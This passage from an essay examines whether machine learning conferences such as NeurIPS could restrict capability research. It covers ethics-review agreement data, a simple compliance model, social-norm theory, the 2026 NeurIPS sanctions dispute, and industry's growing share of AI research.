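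Two of the examples are a problem for anyone who wants to restrict capability research, because each honestly answers a question about harm by describing a capability advance as a safeguard. One paper named the energy used to train transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, as a harm, and offered its own more efficient algorithm as the remedy. Another suggested using human preference data to keep AI systems aligned with human values, the idea behind reinforcement learning from human feedback.

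There is good evidence that the statements were narrow, but only weak evidence that authors avoided contentious risks on purpose. Shevlane argues that peer review encourages bland statements, since the people reading them also influence whether the paper is accepted. An author gains nothing by writing that a new algorithm might contribute to mass unemployment. The repetitive lists that Liu and colleagues found fit this explanation, but they would also fit authors who copied earlier papers or had never considered larger risks. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare what authors write for reviewers with what they say in confidence.

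Ethics reviewers also mostly asked for changes to the writing. Liu and colleagues studied 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers and found that two-thirds recommended adding material, while 6% recommended removing some. Shevlane describes a paper that presented a method for identifying people from how they play chess, which might also work on other behaviour. The program chairs agreed to accept the paper only if it properly discussed the danger. The revised paper added a section arguing that researchers should study the technique in a harmless setting first, and NeurIPS published it with the method included. Shevlane concludes that ethics review governs how researchers write about risk and does little to stop dangerous technology from spreading.

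Some specialists also excused a paper because its whole field shared the problem. In 14 of the 96 reviews, the ethics reviewer described the issue as part of a larger problem. One accepted that a better image generator could help people with bad intentions, but saw no reason to reject the paper, since other kinds of models raised the same concern. This reasoning is fair to an individual author, but applying it consistently would exempt almost all capability research.

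These reviews are not a representative sample. They cover every accepted paper that went through ethics review but few of the rejected ones, and 215 flagged papers are missing. Ethics reviewers may have been harsher about the missing papers, but outsiders cannot easily check because NeurIPS keeps flags private.

### Would screening, specialists or training help?

Keyword screening takes little effort and has already caught papers that reviewers missed. Bengio and colleagues recommended doing it systematically, and the 2022 organisers searched again for terms such as "facial recognition". It works for problems with a standard name, and best for withdrawn datasets. A search for capability advances would have to use words like "efficient" or "outperforms", which appear throughout machine learning papers. A narrow search for work on designing pathogens, for example, looks much more promising,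 so screening is useful for preventing misuse but not for slowing progress.

Specialists seem to agree with one another more than ordinary reviewers do. Among the 2021 NeurIPS ethics reviewers, disagreement over whether a paper had an ethical issue was about half what chance would produce, while disagreement in the original flags was only 11% below chance. This comparison somewhat overstates the specialists' advantage, because they saw only papers that someone had already singled out and may have influenced each other in a shared discussion.

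ACL's 2024 conference had its ethics chairs filter flagged papers before any full review. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), 391 papers were flagged, and the chairs thought 75 needed a full review. The reported decisions were 1 paper with no issue, 24 with minor issues, 27 with major issues and 4 recommendations to reject. Almost every paper that reached a decision had an issue, whereas at NeurIPS in 2021 a third apparently had none. But a chair also took part in each full review, so the chairs were in effect confirming their own selection. Filtering also misses papers that nobody flagged.

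A panel needs the right specialists, too. Of the 105 ethics reviewers at NeurIPS in 2021, 92 had expertise in discrimination, bias or fairness, an area in which reviewers flagged 34 papers. Only 34 had expertise in privacy and security, for which 51 papers were flagged. The conference did not require ethics reviewers to read whole papers, but they found that they often had to, within a short review period. A panel on capabilities would need people who can predict what a new training method will lead to, and it is much less clear who those people are or how to test their ability.

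Better instructions would remove some of the noise. The 2021 form wrongly listed plagiarism as an ethical issue, which sent reviewers' complaints about misconduct to the wrong people. Luccioni and colleagues report that 115 of the 419 main-track papers flagged in 2022 had no category. The organisers checked those 115 by hand and found no apparent problem in 103 of them. The form had no space for reviewers to explain their concerns. Alikhani and Prabhakaran describe a simple fix: ACL Rolling Review requires anyone who flags a paper for in-depth review to justify the flag.

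It is unclear whether training would make reviewers agree about hard cases. NeurIPS gave reviewers little guidance in 2020 on what counted as harm. An organiser told Shevlane that the requirements for impact statements were deliberately vague, in the hope that precedents would build up, so clearer standards could probably help. But the 2022 and 2023 retrospectives don't report a repeat of the two-committee test, so they can't show whether the later guidance improved agreement.

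Giving every paper two committees would catch more, but it would take much more reviewing work, and the organisers would have to decide what to do when the committees disagreed. In the 2021 sample, acting on a flag from either committee would have affected 42 papers, while acting only when both agreed would have affected three. At the size of NeurIPS 2025, those figures would be about 1,030 and about 70. NeurIPS faced a similar choice over acceptances in its experiment, and it accepted papers that either committee wanted unless they had a fatal flaw, which let in 92 extra papers. A venue worried about catastrophe might want to restrict papers just as readily, but it would then restrict a great many on one committee's judgement alone.

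### From ethics flags to capability judgements

A capability rule could be easier to apply than ethics review, depending on what reviewers have to judge. They can tell from the abstract whether a paper's main result is cheaper training, and two committees would probably agree on that most of the time. If they have to judge whether publishing the paper is dangerous, agreement could be worse than the 2021 figures. The flag counts don't show how often reviewers would agree in either case, because NeurIPS never asked them to look for general capability advances.

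Committees in the 2021 experiment agreed least on rare choices, which suggests they would apply a narrow rule against misuse inconsistently. A broad rule for slowing progress would be more like the ordinary decision to accept or reject, on which committees agreed more often. But at NeurIPS 2025, the 23% disagreement rate seen for acceptance would have meant that the outcome for nearly 5,000 papers depended on which committee reviewed them. I think this is a serious problem for a broad rule even if one accepts its purpose, because authors would have good reason to regard the outcome as luck.

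The existing data do not show how reviewers and authors would behave if a flag could keep a paper out. In 2021, a flag usually led to a request for another paragraph. With more at stake, conscientious reviewers might hesitate to flag a paper, while a reviewer with a competing project might not. Authors would contest flags that they now accept. Among the 2021 ethics reviews that Liu and colleagues read, authors who replied were generally open to at least some of the suggestions, but it is easy to agree to a suggestion that only requires adding half a page.

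Two committees could also agree perfectly and still be wrong, because they share a fashionable worry or both overlook the same unfamiliar danger. The lack of papers known to be harmless would again make it hard to check their accuracy.

A venue could at least measure agreement before it restricted anything. It could add a capability question to the review form, promise to ignore the answers when deciding on papers, and compare the answers from two committees. Organisers could learn something about a broad rule from a sample the size of the 2021 one. For a narrow rule against misuse, they would need several thousand papers or a sample deliberately stocked with suspicious ones, because a 3% flag rate in 882 papers left only three that both committees flagged.

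## Why do researchers obey a venue, and what happens when they refuse?

Even if reviewers always agreed on which papers to restrict, authors would still have to comply. Their willingness depends partly on whether they believe other authors obey the same rule.

### Why people follow norms

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), defines a social norm by what people expect of one another. People follow a norm if they believe that enough others follow it, and that enough others think they should follow it and may punish them if they don't. A researcher who would withhold a dangerous paper regardless of what others did is acting on personal conviction, but most people's cooperation depends more on what others do.

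When people's beliefs about what others do conflict with their beliefs about what others approve of, the beliefs about what others do seem to matter more. Bicchieri and Xiao tested this in *Do the Right Thing: But Only if Others Do So* (2009) by having people divide money with a stranger. Some participants learned both how earlier participants had behaved and what earlier participants thought people should do. When the two conflicted, people mostly followed the behaviour.

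A norm against publishing capability research is harder to maintain because researchers can easily see when someone breaks it but rarely see when someone follows it. They see each new preprint on cheaper training, but not the papers that others withheld. A venue could partly correct this by announcing each year how many papers authors had delayed or withheld, without describing them.

### Starting with small penalties

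Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that where the sharing lasted, members usually watched one another, had a say in the rules, and punished first offences lightly and repeat offences more heavily. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone in the common forest out of season could accept a little sake as the penalty. Ostrom argued that a small penalty shows offenders that they have been noticed and assures everyone else that they are not the only ones obeying.

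NeurIPS treats careless reviewers in a similar way. Under its 2026 handbook, organisers first tell each paper's authors which of them are also reviewers, then send those reviewers several reminders. Late reviewers and their co-authors cannot see the reviews of their own papers until the late reviews are in, or until two days before the response period ends. Organisers ask people who write poor reviews to fix the problems, and reject their papers only as a last resort.

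These steps work because a late review is easy to spot and the reviewer can still write it. A dangerous paper is harder to spot, and if a venue warns authors for posting a restricted method, the method stays public. The venue would have to make the first penalty severe enough to deter people, which Ostrom's communities avoided doing. Members of those communities also had few places to go, since a farmer cannot move a field to another irrigation system, whereas an author can send a paper to another conference the same week.

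### A simple model of compliance

Suppose a venue has asked some authors to keep a paper private, and they are deciding whether to post it anyway. If they care only about their own interests, they will obey when

p × V > G

Here p is the chance that the venue detects the breach and punishes it, V is the value of the access an author would lose, and G is what the author gains by publishing anyway. The table gives V and G in months of work that each author would give up for the same benefit. The numbers are illustrative.

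| | Student | Company team |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of punishment (p) | 50% | 50% |
| Value of lost access (V) | 24 months | 2 months |
| Expected loss (p × V) | 12 months | 1 month |
| Gain from publishing anyway (G) | 6 months | 6 months |
| Decision | Obeys | Publishes |
| Chance of punishment needed | More than 25% | Impossible, since V is less than G |

The company team would publish even if punishment were certain, because the six months it would gain outweigh the two it would lose. Better detection therefore would not deter it. The venue would have to offer the team something more valuable, or make publishing less attractive.

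The student obeys only while she thinks the venue will probably act. Detecting a public preprint is easy, but the venue must also decide that the paper is dangerous. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a second committee flagged only about 13% of the papers the first had flagged. If the student faced a 13% chance of punishment, her expected loss would be about three months, and she would publish too. She would be much more likely to be punished for breaking a procedural rule, such as one that requires keeping a paper offline during review.

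On a joint paper, the author with the least to lose can decide for the others by posting the work. If the lab researcher behind the half-cost paper posts it, the student may share the ban. That gives her a reason to argue against posting, but also a reason not to work with the lab.

The inequality leaves out any sense of obligation. Suppose researchers who believe in a rule would give up N months of work to avoid breaking it. They obey when p × V + N > G. For the company team, N would have to exceed five months. A norm could therefore restrain people the venue cannot punish, but they would have to believe in it and probably also expect their competitors to follow it.

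Penalties can weaken that sense of obligation. Gneezy and Rustichini, in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), studied day-care centres in Haifa, some of which began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and lateness stayed high after the fine ended. The parents seem to have started treating lateness as a service they could buy. A frontier lab might similarly treat a two-year ban as a fair exchange for publishing.

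Even a small fee can change authors' behaviour if they can't avoid it. In 2026 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) began charging authors $100 for each paper they submitted after their first. A paper was free if none of its authors had submitted another, and such papers rose from 25% of submissions to 40%, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a Chinese technology site's review of the conference. Other things may have changed between the two years, but the fee probably explains much of the rise. The fee was certain and applied before anybody read the paper, whereas a capability ban would impose a large penalty that authors might well escape.

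### How a venue loses its standing

V depends on who else publishes at the venue, although the model treats it as fixed. Researchers want to appear at NeurIPS partly because other strong researchers do. If the conference bars some of them, acceptance means less to everyone who remains, and the threat of a ban deters them less. A venue has standing when the researchers it judges care about its judgement, and it can lose that standing by enforcing an unpopular rule.

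A small extension shows how this could happen. Suppose that the strongest research groups would gain between 0 and 15 months from publishing a restricted paper, spread evenly across that range, and that each faces an expected loss of 12 months from doing so. In the first year 80% of them obey, and the venue bars the rest. If the value of access to the venue falls in proportion to the share of groups that remain, the expected loss drops to 9.6 months. Only 64% of the original groups then obey in the second year, and 51% in the third.

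Now suppose that no group would gain more than 10 months by breaking the rule. Everyone obeys at first, because the expected loss is 12 months. But if more than a sixth of the groups leave for an unrelated reason, such as a boycott, the expected loss falls below 10 months and some of the others start to break the rule. A penalty that deters every group one year can therefore start to fail the next.

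Real prestige would fall more slowly than this. Hiring committees keep counting papers from famous conferences out of habit, and NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of its submissions, so it could easily fill the empty places. But the replacement papers would be weaker on average, and people attend partly to meet the researchers behind the best papers. Organisers who foresee the damage may decide not to punish a major lab at all, and if researchers expect that, p falls before anyone has broken the rule.

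### Preprints and rival venues

An author who loses access to NeurIPS loses only what other venues cannot replace. If the student could get 80% of the same value elsewhere, her loss would fall from 24 months to 4.8. With a 50% chance of punishment, her expected loss would be 2.4 months, less than the six she gains by publishing, so she would publish. At these odds and with this gain, the threat works only if her alternatives are worth less than half as much as NeurIPS.

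Preprints already provide some of that value. The handbook says NeurIPS permits them partly so that authors can have "the date-stamp of a public preprint", which helps establish who made a discovery first. A restricted author would still lose the conference's endorsement and the chance to present there, which matter most to people without an established reputation.

Other conferences can also endorse a paper. NeurIPS forbids authors to submit a paper elsewhere while it is under review, but they can do so once it is rejected. A paper on image generation could go to CVPR, where a NeurIPS rule would not apply and where that subject was among the most popular in 2026. The Computer Vision Foundation reported that CVPR received 16,092 submissions, 24% more than the year before, and accepted 4,089.

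NeurIPS also has a journal track, which this year includes 88 papers that journals have already accepted. Eight are from the *Annals of Statistics* and the rest are from TMLR and JMLR. Unless a capability rule also covered this track, an author rejected from the main track could publish the work in a journal and present it at NeurIPS a year or two later.

A joint rule by NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR would leave authors with far fewer alternatives of similar standing. But any one of the three could attract strong papers by leaving the agreement, and researchers could also found a new venue, as they did with JMLR. In 2001, forty members of the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned in support of JMLR, which made its papers free to read and became one of the field's leading journals. Its founders wanted to make research easier to access, but authors who wanted to escape a capability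 restriction could use the same method.

### What researchers say they support

In a 2019 survey, most machine learning researchers agreed, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat, that research institutions should review work that might do harm before it is published. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. The survey went to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 answered at least part of it. Those who knew more about AI safety, or thought it deserved higher priority, were more likely to support review.

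This is weaker support for a capability restriction than it sounds. The question was about firms, governments and universities seriously discussing the ethics of publishing their own research, not about whether a conference should be able to refuse a paper. In the same survey, 84% said authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, while only 22% said that of the trained model. Many respondents would presumably have accepted OpenAI's decision to publish a paper on GPT-2 and hold back the full model, but a rule that kept the half-cost method private would have withheld what they most wanted authors to share.

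The response rate was 17%, and respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities and had weaker citation records. The survey therefore under-represents some of the people whose compliance would matter most. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academic and industry researchers' views on what people should share, which is slightly reassuring.

The survey also came before ChatGPT, so its main value now is historical. In a larger survey from 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers what rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Roughly 35% chose slower progress, 38% faster, and the rest the current speed. A norm meant to slow the field would have divided researchers almost evenly. Most respondents wanted more research on reducing AI risks, but people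 can want that without being willing to withhold a paper.

Neither result shows what researchers expect of one another, and on Bicchieri's account a norm depends on those expectations. Two researchers may both favour withholding a dangerous paper and still publish, because each expects the other to publish. A better survey would ask researchers whether they would withhold a specific paper, and how many of their colleagues they think would. If most respondents underestimated their colleagues' willingness, a venue could strengthen the norm just by publishing the answers.

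The survey's clearest result was about weapons. Of the respondents, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their employer took up such work. These are statements of intention, which are easy to make. Still, the clearest ban in NeurIPS's ethics code is also about weapons, and venues could probably most easily enforce rules that submitting researchers already believe in.

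### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute of 2026

This spring's dispute over the NeurIPS sanctions rule is the best recent evidence of what a venue's authors can do when they act together, although it wasn't about dangerous research. Chinese researchers and their professional societies led the opposition.

The dates in the table come mainly from The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

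| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 23 | NeurIPS publishes a handbook that bars submissions from sanctioned institutions |
| March 25 | The China Computer Federation (CCF) asks researchers to stop submitting papers and reviewing, and threatens to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended venues |
| March 26 | The Chinese Association of Automation calls for a boycott and says it will remove NeurIPS from its own list |
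| March 27 | The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stops funding travel to NeurIPS 2026 and says its programmes will not count that year's papers; NeurIPS corrects the rule and apologises |
| March 31 | CAST keeps its measures but explains their limits |
| May 6 | Deadline for full papers |

The original clause referred to the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, a US Treasury list of people and organisations that Americans generally may not do business with. But the handbook linked to a search tool that also covers other sanctions lists. Reuters reported in *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (The Standard) that the rule effectively banned Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference, and the chipmaker SMIC.

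Accounts differ on whether these companies were on the SDN list. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) places Huawei and SMIC on it in its summary. This is probably a mistake, because NeurIPS ended the ban by narrowing its rule to that list, which would not have readmitted companies on it. Global Times counted 873 Chinese entities on the SDN list, so the corrected rule still excluded some Chinese organisations.

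Some people refused to work for the conference before any correction came. In its summary, Caixin Global named two Tencent researchers who declined senior roles. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no connection to a listed institution, announced on March 26 that she would not review for NeurIPS this year. Reviewers have power that authors lack, because NeurIPS can replace a withdrawn paper with one it would have rejected, but it still needs people to review the 20,000 others.

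### Mistake or pressure?

NeurIPS blamed miscommunication between its foundation and its lawyers. The mismatch between the clause and the link supports this, since people who meant to ban Huawei would probably have named the right list. The organisers also said the corrected policy matched NeurIPS's past practice and that of other international conferences.

The other explanation is that NeurIPS gave way to pressure. It corrected the rule two days after CCF called for a boycott and on the same day as CAST's announcement. It also had a lot to lose. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) cites an analysis in which China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a blog analysis, argues that China had leverage over the conference.

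The problem seems to have gone beyond a wrong link. NeurIPS had for the first time made sanctions compliance a condition of submitting, according to Caixin, as relayed in the Taiwanese news report *AI頂級會議拒受制裁機構論文 中國多家學會抗議* (聯合新聞網). In earlier years it usually dealt with such cases individually, after accepting a paper. If that is right, somebody chose to apply the check earlier, even if nobody meant to apply it so widely.

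The explanations are largely compatible. A mistake probably explains why the rule was so broad, and pressure probably explains why it was corrected so quickly. Nobody knows how long NeurIPS would have taken if only a few authors had complained. The organisers did not want the broad rule, so the episode also can't show how they would respond to a boycott over a rule they believed in. They would have more reason to keep that rule, but they would face the same losses.

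In terms of the model, CAST put pressure on NeurIPS as a venue does on an author, by making access less valuable. Suppose that a Chinese student values access to NeurIPS at 24 months, and half of that comes from having the paper count at home. If it no longer counts, she would lose only 12 months from a ban, or an expected six. That equals her gain from publishing a restricted paper, so the threat of a ban no longer deters her. A government body outside the field could weaken a safety rule in the same way.

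### Who stayed away?

CAST kept its measures after the apology, but they were milder than the word "boycott" suggests. In its second statement, reported in 聯合新聞網's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議*, CAST said it would still recognise NeurIPS papers from 2025 and earlier, and that researchers with 2026 papers could apply to have a national society assess them. It did not decide how to treat papers from 2027 onwards. It also said that it would not interfere with anyone's decision to submit and that other institutions could set their own policies. This resembles the approach Ostrom described, because the penalty was limited, allowed for appeal and could later be made harsher or dropped.

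Informal pressure may have gone further than the official measures. In April, a Chinese scientist who had served as a NeurIPS area chair told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit. Although CAST had promised not to link submissions to politics, they feared that others would see a NeurIPS paper as politically incorrect and that it would hurt their careers. Another researcher was still undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in different countries and had different priorities.

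The boycott didn't visibly shrink the conference. NeurIPS 2026 had roughly 92,000 reviews, which suggests slightly more submissions than the year before. Chinese submissions could still have fallen if other countries sent more, but it would take a count by country to tell. Some prominent Chinese researchers are taking part. Liu Tie-Yan, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is one of six invited speakers at the main site in Sydney. 雷峰网 went through past programmes and described him as the first person working at a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue.

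CCF moved IJCAI from its top category to the second, yet Chinese researchers sent the conference more than 4,000 papers in 2026, over 60% of the total. 雷峰网 concluded that people may overestimate CCF's influence on where researchers submit. But 雷峰网 doesn't say whether CCF announced the downgrade before the submission deadline. If the announcement came later, researchers could not have taken it into account.

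The longer-term effect may be to strengthen rival venues. The former area chair quoted by The Wire China said that CAST and other national bodies had asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make their events more competitive. If they succeed, authors in China will have a better alternative to any American-run conference, and a rule agreed by NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR would cover less of the field.

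Researchers might find it harder to organise against a safety norm than against the sanctions rule. The sanctions rule excluded people because of where they worked, so researchers in one country shared a grievance and already had organisations to voice it. A rule based on a paper's content would affect authors everywhere. But Chinese societies could easily regard a ban on capability research as an attempt to preserve an American lead, especially if American companies kept doing the research in private. Organisers who wanted a safety rule also could not end a dispute over it by correcting a link, as they did with the sanctions rule.

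### The boycott of *Nature Machine Intelligence*

In 2018, researchers refused to support *Nature Machine Intelligence* before it had published anything. Springer Nature planned to charge readers for the new journal, in a field whose main journal and conferences were free to read. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, organised a statement, and the more than 3,000 people who signed it promised not to submit to the journal, review for it or edit it.

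The boycott failed to stop the journal, which launched in January 2019 and attracted well-known authors, but the main conferences and JMLR remained free to read. In the model's terms, signatories gave up access to a venue that was worth little to them at the time, because they already had better-established places to publish. If signatories later changed their minds, nobody could punish them beyond pointing it out.

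A safety norm would require much more of researchers than the 2018 pledge did. The signatories wanted research to be easier to access, which also helped them as authors, and they could keep their promise while publishing everything they wrote. Researchers who agreed to withhold capability research would have to leave some of their own results unpublished. Collecting 3,000 signatures for that would be harder, and a signature would be weaker evidence that the person would comply.

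### The IEEE and Huawei

The closest precedent for the sanctions dispute came in May 2019, after the US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes many journals and runs conferences, told its editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers or editors. Huawei's researchers could still submit papers and attend conferences. Chinese scientists objected, and a Peking University professor publicly resigned from IEEE editorial boards. The China Computer Federation (CCF) suspended cooperation with IEEE's Communications Society. In early June, IEEE lifted the restriction, saying that the US Department of Commerce had clarified what the law allowed.

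As in the 2026 case, the organisation changed course within days of a Chinese protest and gave a legal reason. IEEE's legal explanation is somewhat stronger because it could cite an answer from the government. IEEE had also faced a similar episode before. According to The Transmitter, the US Treasury in 2004 reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. The reversal let IEEE journals keep reviewing and copyediting work from countries such as Iran and Cuba.

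The 2019 rule was narrower than a safety norm in one respect, because it limited who could judge papers but left Huawei's authors free to publish. It also depended on a legal question that a government department could answer. If authors and a venue disagreed about whether a new training method was too dangerous to publish, no equivalent authority could settle the question, and a boycott could continue until one side gave way.

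## How does the growth of industry research weaken enforcement?

A company can get around a venue's rule without a boycott by publishing on its own website, or by using the research internally and publishing nothing. It may also influence the rule before the venue adopts it, because its employees write and review papers for the same conferences, which it also helps fund. This matters more as companies do a larger share of the research.

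### Industry's share of AI research

Companies make nearly all the leading AI models but write a minority of the papers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has the newest counts of both. The best data on the researchers themselves are American. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census job records. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed about 150,000 computer scientists worldwide through their conference papers and online career profiles.

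| Measure | Industry's share | What counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 91.6% | Models made by companies without a university partner | Stanford HAI |
| AI researchers in the US, 2019 | 68% | People who have published and work outside higher education | Akcigit and colleagues |
| New computer science PhDs, class of 2020 | 53% | Jobs three years after the degree | Miserocchi and colleagues |
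| AI papers at academic conferences | Over 45% | Papers with at least one author from industry | Miserocchi and colleagues |
| All AI papers, 2024 | 11.5% | Computer science publications with known affiliations | Stanford HAI |

The model figure comes from a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, which includes models that advanced the state of the art, were historically important or were heavily cited. Of the 95 models it listed for 2025, companies made 87 and universities made one. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) made the most. A rule aimed at the most capable systems would therefore have to affect a few companies.

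The two figures for papers differ because a conference paper with nine university authors and one Google author counts as an industry paper in the 45%. The 11.5% also comes from a much broader pool of journal articles, books and conference papers, many of which have little to do with frontier models. For a venue like NeurIPS, the 45% is more relevant.

Industry also accounts for a much larger share of researchers than of papers. In the US data, its share of researchers rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, while its share of papers rose only from 27% to 32%. On the 2019 figures, a researcher in industry published roughly a fifth as much as one in academia. Part of this difference comes from how the data defines a researcher, since anyone who has published one paper still counts even if they never write another.

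New PhDs have also moved toward industry. The share working in industry three years after graduating was 39% for the class of 2005. Over the same fifteen years, the share at six large technology firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5% to 11%, and the share in tenure-track university jobs fell from 26% to 15%.

Industry's share of computing power is harder to measure. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and finds that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its breakdown by company mostly shows who supplied the chips, with Nvidia above 60%, and doesn't show how much of the capacity industry uses. But the models that took the most computing power to train all come from industry, and large cloud companies are driving the expansion.

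In 2023, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson documented industry's growing dominance of AI research, in both resources and results. At least one measure of published results has since reversed. Companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, not counting papers written jointly with universities. Citation rankings for recent years can still change. Even so, companies now make more than nine in ten notable models while writing fewer of the most-cited papers, as one would expect if they were publishing less of their best work.

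### What companies publish and what they keep

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper's sources, seven current and former DeepMind scientists, said the company wanted to protect its lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers held some papers for up to six months and blocked others, including papers with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models or comparisons that made Gemini look bad. DeepMind also held back work on the weaknesses of OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

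Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that a current Google researcher told a newspaper they could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper today. That 2017 paper introduced the design behind modern language models, including those of Google's competitors.

These accounts all retell the same newspaper report, so they don't confirm one another. They also differ on how firm the embargo is. Xataka On describes six months as the policy for "strategic" work, while ITdaily describes it as the longest delay researchers had experienced. DeepMind replied that it still shares hundreds of papers a year, according to TipRanks' *Google's DeepMind tightens research release amid AI competition*. Both sides could easily be right, because a lab can publish hundreds of papers and still withhold the few that would help a competitor most.

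A conference that wanted to slow progress might impose a similar delay, but DeepMind can delay a paper before a preprint appears and keep using the result in the meantime.

Younger companies often publish very little. 科学网's *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (2026), a report on a Chinese science news site, describes a study by John Ioannidis of Stanford and his colleagues. They searched for papers led by any of 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, and found none for over half of them. The companies had led 2,077 papers in total, a third of them preprints, and accounted for about 0.1% of the AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI received nearly 40% of all the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers.

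The study counted a paper only if a company researcher was its first or corresponding author, so it missed papers in which employees had smaller roles. It also left out blog posts and technical reports. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, pointed out that many companies now announce their work in these formats because peer review can take months or years. He thought the choice between a journal and a blog mattered less than whether a company released enough code, data or model weights for others to check its claims.

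By that standard, companies are also becoming more closed. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for only four. In 2020, the numbers of models with withheld and open-source training code were about equal. Developers released 45 of the 95 models through an interface that lets customers send requests to a model without getting a copy, which was the most common form of release.

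Shevlane explains that a company that keeps a model on its own computers has more control than a conference does, because it can turn customers away or cut them off later. Once a paper appears at a conference, its authors can expect a citation, but they can't use the conference's rules to stop anybody from applying the work.

Companies can also publish on a large scale without a journal or conference. In October 2026, OpenAI directly released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model that it had not made public. Journals may still review some of them, but a rejection would come after everyone could read the work. Mathematics is not capability research in itself, but the same method of release would work just as well for papers on training AI models.

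Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish about their models, because they worry about trade secrets, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. РБК-Украина's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, a Ukrainian account of the same Reuters investigation, includes the companies' replies. Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators, but says they choose their own methods and reach their own conclusions. OpenAI says it doesn't require full editing of the text, but usually removes confidential information.

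OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on an incident in which AI agents disrupted Hugging Face, though the researchers said their main conclusions remained. When OpenAI reviewed its partners' papers on GPT-2 in 2019, it could refuse permission only on safety grounds. Protecting trade secrets is a much broader reason, and outsiders would need some of the information that companies consider trade secrets to judge the danger. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for independent evaluations and protection from retaliation.

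### What an accepted paper does for a career

A company needs conferences less than the people it hopes to hire do. Miserocchi and colleagues measured how much one acceptance helps an author get hired. They used ICLR because it publishes its reviews and decisions for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. They studied about 18,000 authors who first submitted there between 2017 and 2020, and checked which of them later worked for one of six large technology firms.

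Accepted authors had better papers and different careers to begin with, which would make a simple comparison misleading. The study therefore compared how much each group's employment changed after the decision, a method called difference-in-differences. It gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in review scores, age, education, earlier jobs and publications. The main estimates exclude authors who already worked for one of the six firms in the year before the conference.

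| Position before the conference | Effect of acceptance on the chance of working at a top firm |
|---|---|
| All authors outside the top firms | 4.4 percentage points on average |
| Students and postdocs | 5.7 points on average, and 9.4 by the third year |
| Employees of other companies | 4.2 points on average |
| Academic staff | About 2 points in each of the three years |

These are large effects for a single paper. Even the smaller gain in the unweighted data, 2.4 percentage points, meant that accepted authors moved at a rate 54% higher than rejected authors.

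The method can't remove every difference between the groups. Even after the weighting, accepted papers averaged 0.38 points higher in review than rejected ones, on a scale from 1 to 10. Some accepted papers may have been better in ways employers would have noticed anyway. The data also stop in 2023, and the six firms don't include OpenAI or Anthropic.

Among students and postdocs, acceptance at ICLR made men more likely to join a top firm. It had no lasting effect on women's chances of joining one, but it made women about 7 percentage points more likely to have a tenure-track job one or two years later. A ban from ICLR would therefore have kept some young researchers out of jobs at top firms and others out of tenure-track jobs.

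Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who left universities for industry earned 63% more than similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. If acceptance raises a student's chance of such a move by 9.4 percentage points, one accepted paper is worth roughly 6% of an academic salary on average. This estimate combines two studies of different people and leaves out prestige and academic jobs. It also covers only a single rejection, after which a student can submit the paper to another conference, so a ban from all the major conferences would cost far more.

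The leverage seems to shrink once a researcher has the job. Among researchers already at the six firms, publishing an AI paper did not predict whether they would still be at one of the six the next year. Papers may still help researchers get promoted or move between these firms, which this comparison does not measure. The result fits the earlier model of compliance, in which the student obeys and the company team publishes anyway.

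### What researchers publish after they move

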